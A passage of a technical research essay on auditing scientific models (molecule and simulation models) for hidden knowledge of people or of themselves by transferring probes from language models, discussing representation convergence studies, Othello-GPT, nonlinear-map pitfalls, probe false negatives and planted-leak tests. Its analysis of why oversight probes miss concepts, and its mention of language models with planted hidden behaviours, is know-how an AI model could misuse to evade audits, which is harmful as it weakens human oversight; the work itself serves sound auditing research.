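Several papers from 2026 question how much convergence the original measures established. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two ways scores rise without real agreement. Measures that use all pairwise similarities, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), give positive scores even to unrelated models, and these scores grow as the number of activations rises relative to the number of inputs. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs that could match well by chance.

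Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling. They repeatedly scrambled which caption belonged to which image, recomputed the final score each time, and took a threshold τ that unrelated pairings rarely exceed. The calibrated score is

max[(s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0]

for a measure with a maximum of 1. A raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.125, and a raw score of 0.15 becomes 0.

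Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. CKA correlated at 0.86 with the language model's capability before calibration, but at only 0.45 afterwards. For CKNNA the correlation stayed near 0.87. As language models became more capable, their representations increasingly matched those of vision models in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart items are. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a narrower hypothesis, that models converge to shared local neighbourhoods, which they regard as refining the original hypothesis rather than refuting it.

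In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) doubt that text and image models agree in detail even on which items are neighbours. Huh and colleagues had used only 1,024 image-caption pairs, so an item's ten nearest neighbours could be unlike it. With more items to choose from, a vision model might match a photograph of a car with photographs of other cars in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with captions about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the overlap among ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which is still about 800 times the chance level. Pairs of models of the same type did not show this drop. Koepke and colleagues conclude that text and image models share broad categories but organise the details within them differently.

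In the latest reply, *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the studies disagree partly because they test different things. Using ten neighbours in a larger collection makes the test cover shorter distances and become stricter, which explains at least part of the fall in overlap. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, the overlap stayed nearly stable, as Koepke and colleagues had also found. Shi and colleagues show that the loss of the CKA trend can come from calibrating a maximum over layers. When they compared models at a fixed layer, halfway through or at the end, the calibrated trend kept its direction. They consider global convergence an open question.

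Researchers also disagree about what should count as "global" structure. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) distinguishes which items are related from how far apart they are, and challenges the view that models share only local structure. Its global measure uses minimum spanning trees, which connect all items with the shortest possible total length of links. According to Shi and colleagues, about 88% of the tree links shared by two models join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats a local one. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models align across modalities but sees no good reason to appeal to an underlying Platonic reality.

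These criticisms probably do not explain the finding of shared chemistry, though a shuffled comparison would still be useful. Edamadaka and colleagues used one fixed layer, so choosing among layers could not have inflated their scores. They also had 50,000 structures, so a model with 4,000 activations would have 0.08 activations per input, compared with up to 8 in the data that Gröger and colleagues re-analysed. A neighbourhood of 25 out of 50,000 is also about 20 times narrower than one of 10 out of 1,024. However, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that the test inputs themselves influence measured similarity, so the scores on QM9 may not hold for other molecules.

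The more serious worry for the audit is detail within categories. The traces chemists leave are likely to be at this level, such as a laboratory's preference for one variant among otherwise similar molecules. If language models and molecule models agree on broad chemical classes but organise the members of a class differently, the map could transfer "phenol" well but lose anything that depends on such preferences.

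### Aligning two models without paired examples

An alignment map normally requires inputs that both models can process. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a method that works without such inputs. It uses text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a text, much like the activations at one layer. It needs a collection of embeddings from each model, but the two collections can come from entirely different texts.

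Small networks translate each model's embeddings into a shared space, and from there into either model's own space. Other networks try to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones, and the translators are trained until those networks can no longer do so reliably. With this training alone, a translator could map texts to the wrong places as long as the overall distribution looked right. Jha and colleagues therefore add penalties if an embedding changes when translated to the other model's space and back, or if translation changes the similarities between texts.

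Each translator was trained on two sets of a million passages from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. It was then used to translate embeddings of new passages from the same source, and each result was matched to the closest of 8,192 candidates. Across the 20 ordered pairs of five models, the closest match was the correct passage 82% to 100% of the time. The same translators did much worse on hospital records for many pairs. For one pair, only 1% of the matches were correct, and the correct record ranked about 1,414th on average, compared with about 4,096th for random guessing. For two models that were already very similar, all the matches were still correct.

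Jha and colleagues expect their method to work for networks trained with the same objective and on the same modality, and they assume some knowledge of the hidden documents, such as their language. A language model and a physics model do not share a modality, and usually do not share an objective either. *mini-vec2vec (2025)* replaces the translation networks with linear transformations, which would make a transferred probe easier to analyse but would not remove the need for similar data.

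A one-dimensional example shows the risk for an audit. Suppose each model represents an item by a single number, t in the language model and s in the scientific model, and both sets of numbers follow the same bell curve around zero. The maps s = t and s = −t fit the two distributions equally well, and both preserve all distances. A probe carried through the wrong map would be exactly reversed. Real models have less symmetrical distributions, which helps, but auditors would still need some paired examples to check that the map is right. Pairs are very easy to obtain for molecules, so there is little reason to do without them.

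### Shared inputs in chemistry, biology and physics

How easily auditors can obtain pairs depends on the field.

| Field | Input to the scientific model | Form a language model can process | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small molecules | SMILES or 3D positions of atoms | the same SMILES string | omits most of the 3D shape |
| Proteins | amino acid sequence or 3D structure | the same sequence, as letters | omits the folded shape |
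| Crystals and other materials | 3D positions of atoms in a repeating unit | formula, symmetry and coordinates | long lists of numbers |
| Physical simulations | values on a grid over time | caption or table of numbers | captions are vague, tables enormous |

Language models are most likely to match scientific models in how they represent molecules and proteins, because a standard notation records much of what the scientific model has to represent. Edamadaka and colleagues found that protein sequence models and protein structure models aligned nearly twice as strongly as the best string and 3D models did for small molecules. But those protein models were specialised, and a general language model may get much less from a string of amino acids.

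Language models represent numerical data poorly when it is written out as text. Edamadaka and colleagues also gave their language models the QM9 molecules as lists of atoms and coordinates, and describe the representations as close to noise. A sample of text from one of these models, Qwen3, gives a molecule 20 atoms and a few lines later 19. The same models had aligned well with chemistry models when given SMILES, so the notation made the difference.

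Simulations take much more data to describe than molecules. A fluid simulation with three quantities on a grid of 256 by 256 points over 50 time steps contains almost ten million numbers, too many for most language models to take in as text. Auditors could use captions instead, such as "turbulent flow behind a cylinder", but thousands of different simulations fit that caption, and the source probe would give them all the same score. The map could therefore learn only the distinctions present in the captions. Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions improve the alignment between language and vision models, so captions generated from a simulation's settings and measured features would probably work better than short labels, though they would still describe only physics.

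Researchers can find physical concepts in a scientific model without using any text. *Physics Steering* (2025) does this in Walrus, a large model trained on physical simulations. The researchers choose simulations from two contrasting physical regimes and compute the mean difference between the model's activations for them. They average this difference over all grid positions, so that it describes the physical feature and not its location, and then add it to the activations to steer the model's output.

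This method cannot replace probes built from text, because nobody can choose simulations with and without somebody's beliefs the way they can for a physical feature. But it could provide known answers for testing those probes, as chemistry software would in the phenol experiment. Auditors could transfer a text-derived probe for a physical feature into Walrus, using captioned simulations as the shared inputs, and compare it with the direction obtained directly from the simulations.

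## When the text concept does not match what the scientific model represents

An alignment map that is accurate for chemistry can still produce a useless probe if the language model's score for the text concept is the same for all the molecules, or varies for reasons unrelated to people.

### One target model, three different results

Suppose a target model computes only two activations for each molecule. The first, c, measures how closely the molecule resembles known drugs (its drug-likeness). The second, s, measures how closely the molecule matches the style of one laboratory. Over the shared inputs, c and s are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. An audit should find s, because it carries information about people.

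The source probe detects text about people. The transferred probe is in effect a regression of the source probe's scores on c and s, so it depends entirely on how those scores vary from molecule to molecule. The table gives three possibilities, assuming that the noise is unrelated to c and s and that there are enough shared inputs to average it out. The last two columns show how well the transferred probe separates molecules that are above average in drug-likeness, or in style, from those below average.

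| Source probe's score | Transferred probe, without its constant | AUROC for drug-likeness | AUROC for style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every molecule | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 + 0.2c + noise | 0.2c | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 + 0.2s + noise | 0.2s | 0.5 | 1 |

If the language model represents every SMILES string as equally unrelated to people, the transferred probe has weights of zero. The auditors then find nothing, even though the target model represents the laboratory's style perfectly. If the score rises with drug-likeness, perhaps because the language model associates drugs with patients, the transferred probe responds strongly to some molecules and not to others. The auditors may then mistake drug-likeness for knowledge of people in their report, and they still miss the laboratory's style. The audit succeeds only if the score already rises with that style.

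The target model is the same each time. The audit can find only what the source probe already detects on the shared inputs, even with a better map or a larger target model.

The small coefficient of 0.2 does no harm in itself, because multiplying all of a probe's weights by the same positive number leaves the order of the scores unchanged. Noise is more of a problem. Suppose the noise has a variance of 1, the target layer has 800 uncorrelated activations instead of two, and there is no penalty on the weights. The transferred probe's scores would then correlate with s at about 0.84 with 50,000 shared inputs, but only about 0.42 with 5,000.

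A real language model rarely gives every molecule exactly the same score. Its scores vary slightly with the length of the string or the symbols in it, and the regression will fit that variation. Because AUROC ignores scale, a probe built on these meaningless fluctuations looks much like any other. Auditors should examine the source probe's scores before fitting a map, and check whether any variation remains after accounting for length, elements and other simple properties.

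Mixtures are also likely. If the score is 0.2c + 0.1s, the transferred probe correlates at 0.89 with drug-likeness (c) and 0.45 with style (s). Auditors could subtract the part of the score that known chemical properties predict, which here would leave only the style term, 0.1s. In real data, this would probably remove some of the style too, because a laboratory's style consists of chemical properties.

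### Concepts that no molecule expresses

We should expect a constant score for many concepts about people, because the scientific model's inputs cannot express them. For example, no SMILES string can represent a barista's mistaken belief that a pitcher still holds oat milk, which English can describe.

Famous molecules are a partial exception. A language model may recognise the string for thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, because it was trained on pages that give both its structure and its history. The score for people might then rise for thalidomide and other well-known drugs. But the target model was never trained on those pages, so the regression could reproduce the score only from structural features that well-known drugs share, which would make it another probe for drug-likeness.

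Other concepts fail because they apply to almost every molecule. Chemists made practically all the molecules in a database of measured drug activity, so "a person made this" has almost no negative examples there. A molecule model could learn from such data how people differ, for instance that one laboratory uses more fluorine than another. But probes for people usually learn to distinguish text that mentions people from text that does not. A probe that contrasts two kinds of people, such as cautious and adventurous chemists, might at least give different results for different molecules.

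Preferences that all chemists share are harder still to detect. If all chemists avoid one kind of molecule because it is expensive and another because it falls apart, both are missing from the data. A model trained on that data cannot distinguish the human reason from the physical one.

### Black and white, mine and yours

A language model and a scientific model can also represent the same facts in different terms. The best-documented case comes from a model of the board game Othello, although that work did not involve transferring probes. In Othello, two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc turns over any opposing discs that it encloses in a line.

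Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022, *Emergent World Representations*) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model received only lists of squares, with no board, colours or rules, and learned to predict the next move. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. Othello has four possible opening moves, and when the researchers removed every game that began with a particular one of them from the training data, the error rate was still 0.02%, so the model had not simply memorised sequences.

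They then fitted probes for whether each square was black, white or empty. The best linear probes were wrong 20.4% of the time, not much better than 26.7% on an untrained network. Small nonlinear probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. It looked as if the model represented the board in a form that no linear probe could read.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) kept the linear probe but changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine", for discs of the player whose turn it was, and "yours", for the opponent's. Linear probes for colour reached at most 75.0% accuracy in these tests, slightly below the earlier result, while linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6%. The model also uses the directions these probes found. When the researchers added them to the activations to change a disc's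 owner, the model's predicted moves had an average of 0.10 errors on the altered board, compared with 2.72 when the activations were left unchanged.

As *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out, this is the more natural description for the model because the rules make a move's legality depend only on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent.

Arithmetic shows why the colour probes failed. Let m be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let r be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc's colour is then b = m × r, where b is 1 for black and −1 for white.

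| To move | Disc belongs to | r | m | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | the player to move | 1 | 1 | 1 (black) |
| Black | the opponent | 1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| White | the player to move | −1 | 1 | −1 (white) |
| White | the opponent | −1 | −1 | 1 (black) |

Together, m and r determine the colour completely. But if the four rows are equally common, the average of m × b is 0, and so is the average of r × b. A linear regression of colour on m and r therefore gives both a weight of zero. (The real colour probes did better than guessing partly because they could still detect empty squares.)

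Othello-GPT has a nearly perfect representation of the board, but an audit could miss it if the probe were built from English commentary, in which people write that Black holds a corner. The source probe would represent colour, a linear alignment map would reduce it to almost nothing, and the auditors might conclude that the model has no representation of the board.

This case has a simple repair. Nanda reports in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that a linear colour probe is nearly perfect if fitted only on positions with the same player to move, and that it works reasonably well on the other positions if its output is reversed. Auditors could likewise fit separate alignment maps on different groups of shared inputs. But they would have to know how to divide the inputs, and nothing in ordinary English about Othello suggests dividing them by whose turn it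 is. Nanda found this division by studying the target model, in which one neuron responded to white on one square and black on another at odd-numbered moves, and to the opposite colours at even-numbered moves.

A probe built from text could similarly miss a chemist's habit in a molecule model. Text might describe a laboratory as favoring fluorine, while the model might represent whether a molecule has more fluorine than expected from the rest of its structure. Converting one into the other requires the expected amount, which differs from molecule to molecule, so a single linear map may fail.

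### One word for many regularities

The word "preference" covers habits that may have nothing in common in the molecules they produce. If one laboratory tends to add fluorine and another tends to build large rings, a molecule model could represent each habit separately without having a variable for preference in general.

Opposite habits can cancel out entirely. Let f be 1 for molecules from a laboratory that uses a lot of fluorine, −1 for molecules from one that avoids it, and 0 for molecules from one with no habit either way. Suppose the text probe detects strong preferences in either direction, so it scores these molecules 1, 1 and 0. If the three kinds are equally common, regressing the scores on f gives a weight of zero, because the positive and negative values of f balance. The transferred probe then does not respond to the habit, even though the target model represents it exactly.

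Coverage can also be uneven. If the language model has processed a lot of text about ten famous laboratories and little about a thousand others, its scores may reflect only the ten. The transferred probe could then seem to work when the auditors test it on well-known drugs, but miss almost every other laboratory that the target model can distinguish.

Othello-GPT also seems to replace a concept with simpler rules. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the complete board, although one would expect it to work out the board first. They suggest that, once most squares are full, cruder features may be enough to find the legal moves, such as whether an empty square lies on the border. The model's representation of the board still influences its moves, since changing that representation late in the game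 had the expected effect. A scientific model might similarly use shortcuts to predict the results of people's choices, some or all of the time, and a probe for the full concept would miss the shortcuts.

### "Self" without a speaker

In English, "I" refers to whoever is speaking or writing. Probes for a self-model in a language model easily pick up this use, as happened with the authorship direction associated with "my" and "I". A SMILES string has no speaker, so a molecule model has no obvious counterpart to what such a probe detects.

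An apparent match with the "mine" direction in Othello-GPT could mislead auditors. The model predicts both players' moves, so "mine" switches between the black and white discs at every turn. It refers to the player to move, not to the model. If a first-person probe from a language model happened to match this direction, the auditors would have an accurate probe and a causal effect on the model's output, but no evidence of a self-model.

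A probe built from text can also miss self-knowledge that a scientific model does have. A molecule model might represent which of its predictions are likely to be wrong, or which molecules resemble its own earlier proposals. Both would be early forms of self-knowledge, but neither has much to do with first-person speech or passages about an AI under test.

Auditors do not need text to build probes for a model's errors or its own proposals. They can hide symbols in molecule strings, record which ones the model fills in wrongly, and fit a probe for those errors on its activations. They could label the model's proposals in the same way. As with the confidence scores of protein predictors, success would not show that the model represents itself as the source of the errors. But the labels would at least concern the model under audit, and auditors would not have to transfer a concept from text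 to the scientific model.

### Giving the language model the paper as well

If the score for people stays constant across bare molecule strings, auditors could add context to the language model's input. Many molecules in public databases come from published papers, so the auditors could give the language model each string with its paper and list of authors, and give the target model the molecule alone. The score would then vary, possibly with the laboratory's style. Nobody appears to have published a test of this with molecules.

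The language model would then act as a labeller. It would read a paper and attach a number to a molecule, and the auditors would look for that number in the target model's activations. For some purposes, the language model is unnecessary and would only add errors. For example, to find out whether a molecule model represents laboratories, the auditors can take the authors' names from the database, as *Clever Hans in Chemistry* did for its classifiers, and fit a probe directly.

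Text could supply labels that no database contains. A paper may mention that the chemists expected a compound to work and were surprised when it failed. A language model could find such remarks in thousands of papers, giving the auditors molecules labelled by what somebody believed. If the target model's activations separated the surprising compounds from the expected ones within the same series, this would be closer to knowledge of beliefs than anything a laboratory's name could reveal. But chemists are often surprised when a compound breaks a general pattern, and a model could represent the pattern without representing anybody's expectations.

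Papers also introduce new confounders. A paper about sleeping pills discusses patients, while one about industrial catalysts may not, so the score for people could reflect only the paper's subject and the type of molecule that goes with it. Auditors could reduce this confounding by shuffling labels only among molecules tested on the same protein. All the molecules in a paper share its text, so splitting them randomly into training and test data would let a probe succeed by detecting their shared core structure. To address a similar problem in activity prediction, *Clever Hans in Chemistry* proposes author-aware splits, which take authorship into account when dividing the data.

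Another possibility is to start from the target model's own variables and describe them in text. Moayeri and colleagues also tried this with image models. They took the vector that each model uses to recognise a class of object, mapped it into CLIP's space, and had a text generator describe it. For three models, the descriptions fitted the class in over 92% of cases. A similar method for molecules might describe a laboratory's direction as "fluorinated rings", which a chemist might then recognise as that laboratory's habit. This method would not need a text probe that responds to people. However, the image classes had everyday names, and an important direction in a molecule model may not have a name.

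Researchers can also train one list of features for several models at once, so that each entry should mean the same thing in every model. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that existing methods align concepts only by their position on the list, while each model still has its own version of the concept. The features would also have to come from shared inputs, so a concept that no molecule expresses would not appear among them.

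### What a more flexible map can and cannot fix

A nonlinear alignment map would solve the Othello problem, since it could multiply m by r, and the fluorine problem, since it could square f. It would not help with a constant score. A map that is flexible enough can itself supply the concept that the auditors are looking for.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied this risk in causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers choose a variable in the algorithm, train a map to locate it in the network's activations, and swap its value between two inputs. If the output changes as the algorithm predicts, they count this as evidence that the network uses the variable.

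In one task, a sentence names two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and the network has to complete it with the recipient's name. With nonlinear maps, the swaps had the predicted effect in 100% of cases even in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect results at every stage of training. Linear maps came close to perfect results only in the fully trained model, and their success followed the model's performance more closely.

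Sutter and colleagues also proved that if the map can be any reversible function, it can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves the task. They assumed, among other things, that each layer keeps all the information in its input. The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data. In one experiment, the learned map failed when the test sentences contained names that were not in its training data.

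These maps connect a network with an algorithm, while the audit connects two networks, but the audit has a similar problem. Suppose the target's activations still contain enough information to reconstruct the SMILES string. A sufficiently powerful map could reconstruct the string and then calculate what the language model would have done with it. The map would predict the source probe's scores perfectly, even though the target model had contributed only a copy of its input. Nanda makes the same point about probes, noting that a powerful enough probe could extract the list of moves from Othello-GPT and work out the board by itself.

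Testing the map on new molecules would show whether it had memorised its training data, but not whether it had learned to redo the language model's work. To detect the latter, auditors need an untrained copy of the target model. If the map does as well on the copy, the concept comes from the map. This comparison made the nonlinear probes of Li and colleagues convincing, because their lowest error on the untrained network was 25.4%, compared with 1.7% on the trained one. If a linear map fails, a small nonlinear map that passes the same test could be a reasonable second attempt.

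Some philosophers set a stricter standard, which *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses. They hold that a claim about what a model represents is justified only if the representation plays a pivotal role in how the model generalises. By this standard, a variable for laboratory style would count as represented only if it helped the target model generalise to molecules unlike those in its training data.

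Linear maps are safer but can also mislead, especially when auditors then test whether the target model uses what they have found. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, invented a grammar rule in which male subjects take singular verbs and female subjects take plural ones. No competent language model follows this rule. Yet they trained a linear map that let them change the verb by swapping the subject's gender. The map had joined two unrelated directions, one that separates male from female subjects and one that makes verbs singular or plural.

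The same pattern appeared in a case that researchers had taken seriously, carrying the one in two-digit addition. The map located an apparent "carry" variable in Llama-3.1-8B, but deleting the two dimensions it relied on lowered the model's accuracy on the sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Models can sometimes compensate for deletions, so this is strong but not conclusive evidence that the variable played no part in the calculation.

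In an audit, a trained intervention could combine a direction that identifies a laboratory with another that raises the predicted activity of a molecule. The model would then seem to base its predictions on the laboratory, even if it does not. Auditors can reduce this risk by fixing the direction in advance, as a transferred probe does, instead of training it to produce the effect they are testing for. They can also delete the direction and see whether the model's ordinary predictions change.

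### Is "person" a natural concept for a molecule model?

All these mismatches would matter less if capable systems tended to arrive at the same concepts whatever their data, and there is some reason to think they do. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that small children learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible unless they already divided the world into much the same things as adults do. They also cite the many recognisable concepts that researchers have found inside neural networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven different language models on Othello and found that the models learned very similar board features.

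Wentworth and Lorell ask when such agreement is guaranteed. They imagine two agents who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's variable has to account for everything that links the two observations. One agent can be sure that its variable, Λ, can be worked out from the other's, whatever the other uses, only if Λ meets two conditions:

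- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: Λ can be worked out from either observation alone, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas. Two separate portions of gas in the same container have the same temperature, and measuring either one is enough to find it. Once the temperature is known, the exact motions in one portion reveal practically nothing about those in the other. The bias of a die works similarly if each observation is a batch of 500 rolls.

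Redundancy is necessary because the other agent can use X₁ itself as its hidden variable. X₁ qualifies because it trivially accounts for whatever X₁ and X₂ have in common. So Λ must be recoverable from X₁ alone, and by the same argument from X₂ alone. Wentworth and Lorell also show that the result holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

"Person" comes close to meeting these conditions in text. Two paragraphs of a biography each make it clear that their subject is a person, which explains much of what they have in common. So it is unsurprising that *Asking without Telling* (2020) found a category for people in two early language models. The researchers let a classifier sort names into its own groups while it learned a simpler yes-or-no task, and the groups partly separated people from other named things.

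A chess player's skill also comes fairly close. Each half of a game gives some indication of skill, and skill explains why players who make good moves in one half tend to make good moves in the other. This may be why Karvonen could read skill so easily from a model trained only on game records.

Molecules are different because a model like MolFormer learns from one string at a time, and nothing in its data indicates that two strings came from the same laboratory. The observations it has to connect are parts of a single molecule. Half a molecule is rarely enough to identify the laboratory, since the classifier in *Clever Hans in Chemistry* usually couldn't do so even from a whole one. The rules of chemical bonding and stability, not the laboratory, explain most of what links the two halves. Laboratory style therefore fails both conditions, and "a person with beliefs and goals" is even further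 from meeting them.

This does not prove that a molecule model has no concept of a person, because two systems may share a concept even when the theorem does not guarantee it. The theorem also assumes that both systems make the same predictions about the observations, which is doubtful for a language model and a molecule model. Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that one variable can be calculated from the other, and a linear map may not be enough to do so.

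The argument suggests looking first at models trained on groups of data that came from the same people. If developers train a chemistry model on all the molecules from a paper at once, each group contains many clues about the same chemists, who account for some of what the molecules have in common. The same is true of a physics model trained on long series of simulations that one researcher set up. In such models, a variable for the people behind the data would be more useful for prediction, and a text concept would be more likely to have a counterpart.

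## How often a leak would be missed, and how to find out

A transferred probe can miss a leak (a false negative) even when the text concept matches something in the target model. How much confidence a negative result deserves depends on the audit's sensitivity, the share of real leaks it detects. Nobody appears to have measured this for a probe transferred from a language model to a scientific model, but auditors could do so by deliberately putting leaks into test models.

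### Why a probe can miss a concept that is present

The model may encode the concept in a form that a linear probe cannot read. This happened with numbers in language models. Earlier probes had recovered a number's value only roughly, which suggested that the models represent numbers imprecisely. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, fitted four kinds of probe to a model's initial activations for each integer from 0 to 999. One kind, designed to detect wave patterns in these activations, recovered the integers almost perfectly in nearly all the models tested. It scored zero when the researchers shuffled the activations among the integers, so the probe was not producing the answers by itself. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that probes of this kind also did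 best on numbers in ordinary sentences.

The improved probe still produced a false negative. It did poorly on OLMo 2 32B, which got only 0.05% of additions wrong and so presumably represents numbers accurately in some other form. Kadlčík and colleagues also had to assume a pattern before they could look for it, and auditors have much less idea what pattern a molecule model would use for facts about people.

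Some concepts depend on a combination of two facts. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, built artificial activations from two hidden values, each 1 or −1, and fitted probes for whether the two were equal. A linear probe did no better than chance, while a probe that could also multiply activations together was right every time. The same arithmetic hid the colour of the discs in Othello-GPT from linear probes, and it may also hide mistaken beliefs, since a person is mistaken when what she believes differs from what is true. If a model encoded the belief and the truth as two separate directions, a linear probe could read each of them but not whether they differed.

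Non-linear probes reduce this problem but can cause false alarms. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a small neural network seemed to read the colours of objects from six language models. Its top ten guesses included the right answer 82% to 88% of the time. But the same kind of network did as well or better on shuffled labels, so its success was not evidence that the models encoded the colours.

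A probe can also miss a leak because it is at the wrong layer. In one experiment in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), researchers suppressed a concept at one layer. A linear probe refitted at that layer had an AUROC of only 0.59, but linear probes could detect the concept again within the next two layers.

A probe's accuracy also depends on how it weights different positions in the input. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes probes that predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer to a multiple-choice question from its activations while it reasons. A linear probe was right 32% of the time, while an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, was right 88% of the time. When the researchers trained the attention probe on random labels, it was right 28% of the time. The information was apparently concentrated at certain tokens. If a laboratory's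 habit affects a molecule model's activations at only a few atoms, averaging over the whole string would dilute the effect.

In *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition*, Civale, Bagdanov and Magi (2026) found a smaller effect of this kind in DNA models. They scored classifiers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. For Evo2-1B, the average score rose from 0.245 to 0.295 when they used each activation's maximum over the sequence instead of its average.

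With too few labelled examples, auditors can miss even a fairly strong signal. Suppose they test a probe on 20 positive and 20 negative molecules, and report a leak only if its AUROC is above a threshold that random guessing would exceed 5% of the time. That threshold is about 0.65, so if the probe's true AUROC is 0.65, they would miss the leak about half the time. With 200 molecules of each kind, the threshold falls to about 0.55, and they would almost never miss the leak with the same probe.

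More complicated probes need more training examples. Lee and Kondor tested whether probes could detect subject-verb agreement in number, using 60 scores from simpler probes as input. In the largest model they tested, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.755. A probe that could use the product of any two scores reached 0.872, but it fitted its training examples almost perfectly, a sign of overfitting. A probe restricted to a single product of two weighted sums of the scores reached 0.955. *GENEB* (2026), a benchmark of genome models, fits its probes with one example, ten examples and the full data. Auditors could do the same to see whether a probe's performance is still rising when they run out of labelled examples.

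Finally, the test inputs may not activate the knowledge. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check of 13 language models in which researchers had planted hidden behaviours. Only seven showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Prompts not meant to trigger the behaviours would probably have revealed even less. Similarly, a molecule model that learned from all the molecules in a paper at once might represent the chemists only after processing several of their molecules, so an audit that presented one molecule at a time would miss that knowledge.

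### What a silent probe is worth

Suppose the auditors think, before the test, that there is a 30% chance of leakage, and that the audit raises a false alarm for 5% of clean models. If the sensitivity is s, Bayes' rule gives the chance of a leak after a silent result:

P(leak | silence) = 0.3(1 − s) / [0.3(1 − s) + 0.7 × 0.95]

If 300 of 1,000 such models leak, the audit correctly finds no leak in 665 of the 700 clean ones. With a sensitivity of 0.6, it also misses 120 of the 300 that leak, so 120 of the 785 negative results are wrong, or about 15%.

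| Sensitivity | Leaks missed out of 300 | Chance of a leak after silence | Chance of a leak after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 15 | 2% | 89% |
| 0.6 | 120 | 15% | 84% |
| 0.1 | 270 | 29% | 46% |

If the probe has a sensitivity of 0.1, getting no response barely lowers the chance of a leak from 30%. At a sensitivity of 0.05, the probe would respond to leaking and clean models equally often, so the chance would stay at exactly 30%.

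The false-alarm rate has little effect on the chance that a leak exists when an audit finds nothing. At a sensitivity of 0.6, doubling the false-alarm rate to 10% would raise that chance only from 15% to 16%. Sensitivity is therefore more important to measure for such an audit.

The 30% is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. If the auditors start from 5% and the sensitivity is 0.1, the chance of a leak after silence is 4.7%. That figure is low almost entirely because the starting assumption was low. Auditors should therefore report the chance before the test as well as the chance after it.

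Auditors should also measure the false-alarm rate for the whole audit rather than for each probe. If an audit uses 20 independent probes, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, about 64% of clean models will set off at least one. To prevent this, auditors have to raise the thresholds, which makes every probe less sensitive.

### Measuring sensitivity with planted leaks

A planted leak is information about people or about the model itself that researchers put into a test model on purpose. They train pairs of twin models with the same design and settings, give one twin in each pair the leak, and run the whole audit on both. The share of planted leaks the audit detects is an estimate of its sensitivity, and the share of clean twins it flags is an estimate of its false-alarm rate.

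For a molecule model, the researchers could invent 50 laboratories and give each a habit, such as preferring one of two similar side groups. They would pick molecules from a large pool to fit these habits, then train one twin on the molecules grouped by laboratory and the clean twin on the same molecules grouped at random. The twins would differ only in whether their training data showed which molecules came from the same laboratory.

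A leak closer to the danger that Kumar and Garrabrant describe would be the decisions of an invented reviewer who approves or rejects molecules and always overlooks the same kind of flaw. To predict these decisions, a model would have to learn the reviewer's blind spot. For the clean twin, the researchers could shuffle the decisions among the molecules.

Random assignment matters because it removes other differences. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) discusses tests for whether a language model has trained on a benchmark's questions, and argues that the only way to make the seen and unseen questions exactly comparable is to split a single collection at random before training and put only one half into the training data.

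The researchers must also confirm that the model learned the planted information, as in the check that six of the 13 language models failed. Counting such failures as missed leaks would make the audit seem less sensitive than it is. The check should test the model's behaviour, such as how well it predicts the reviewer's decisions. If the researchers checked with a linear probe instead, they would keep only the leaks that linear probes can detect and so overestimate the audit's sensitivity.

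#### How many planted leaks are enough

Even if an audit detects every planted leak, its true sensitivity may be below 1. With a true sensitivity of s, the chance of detecting all n leaks is sⁿ. The usual 95% lower bound is the value of s at which this chance is 5%:

s = 0.05^(1/n)

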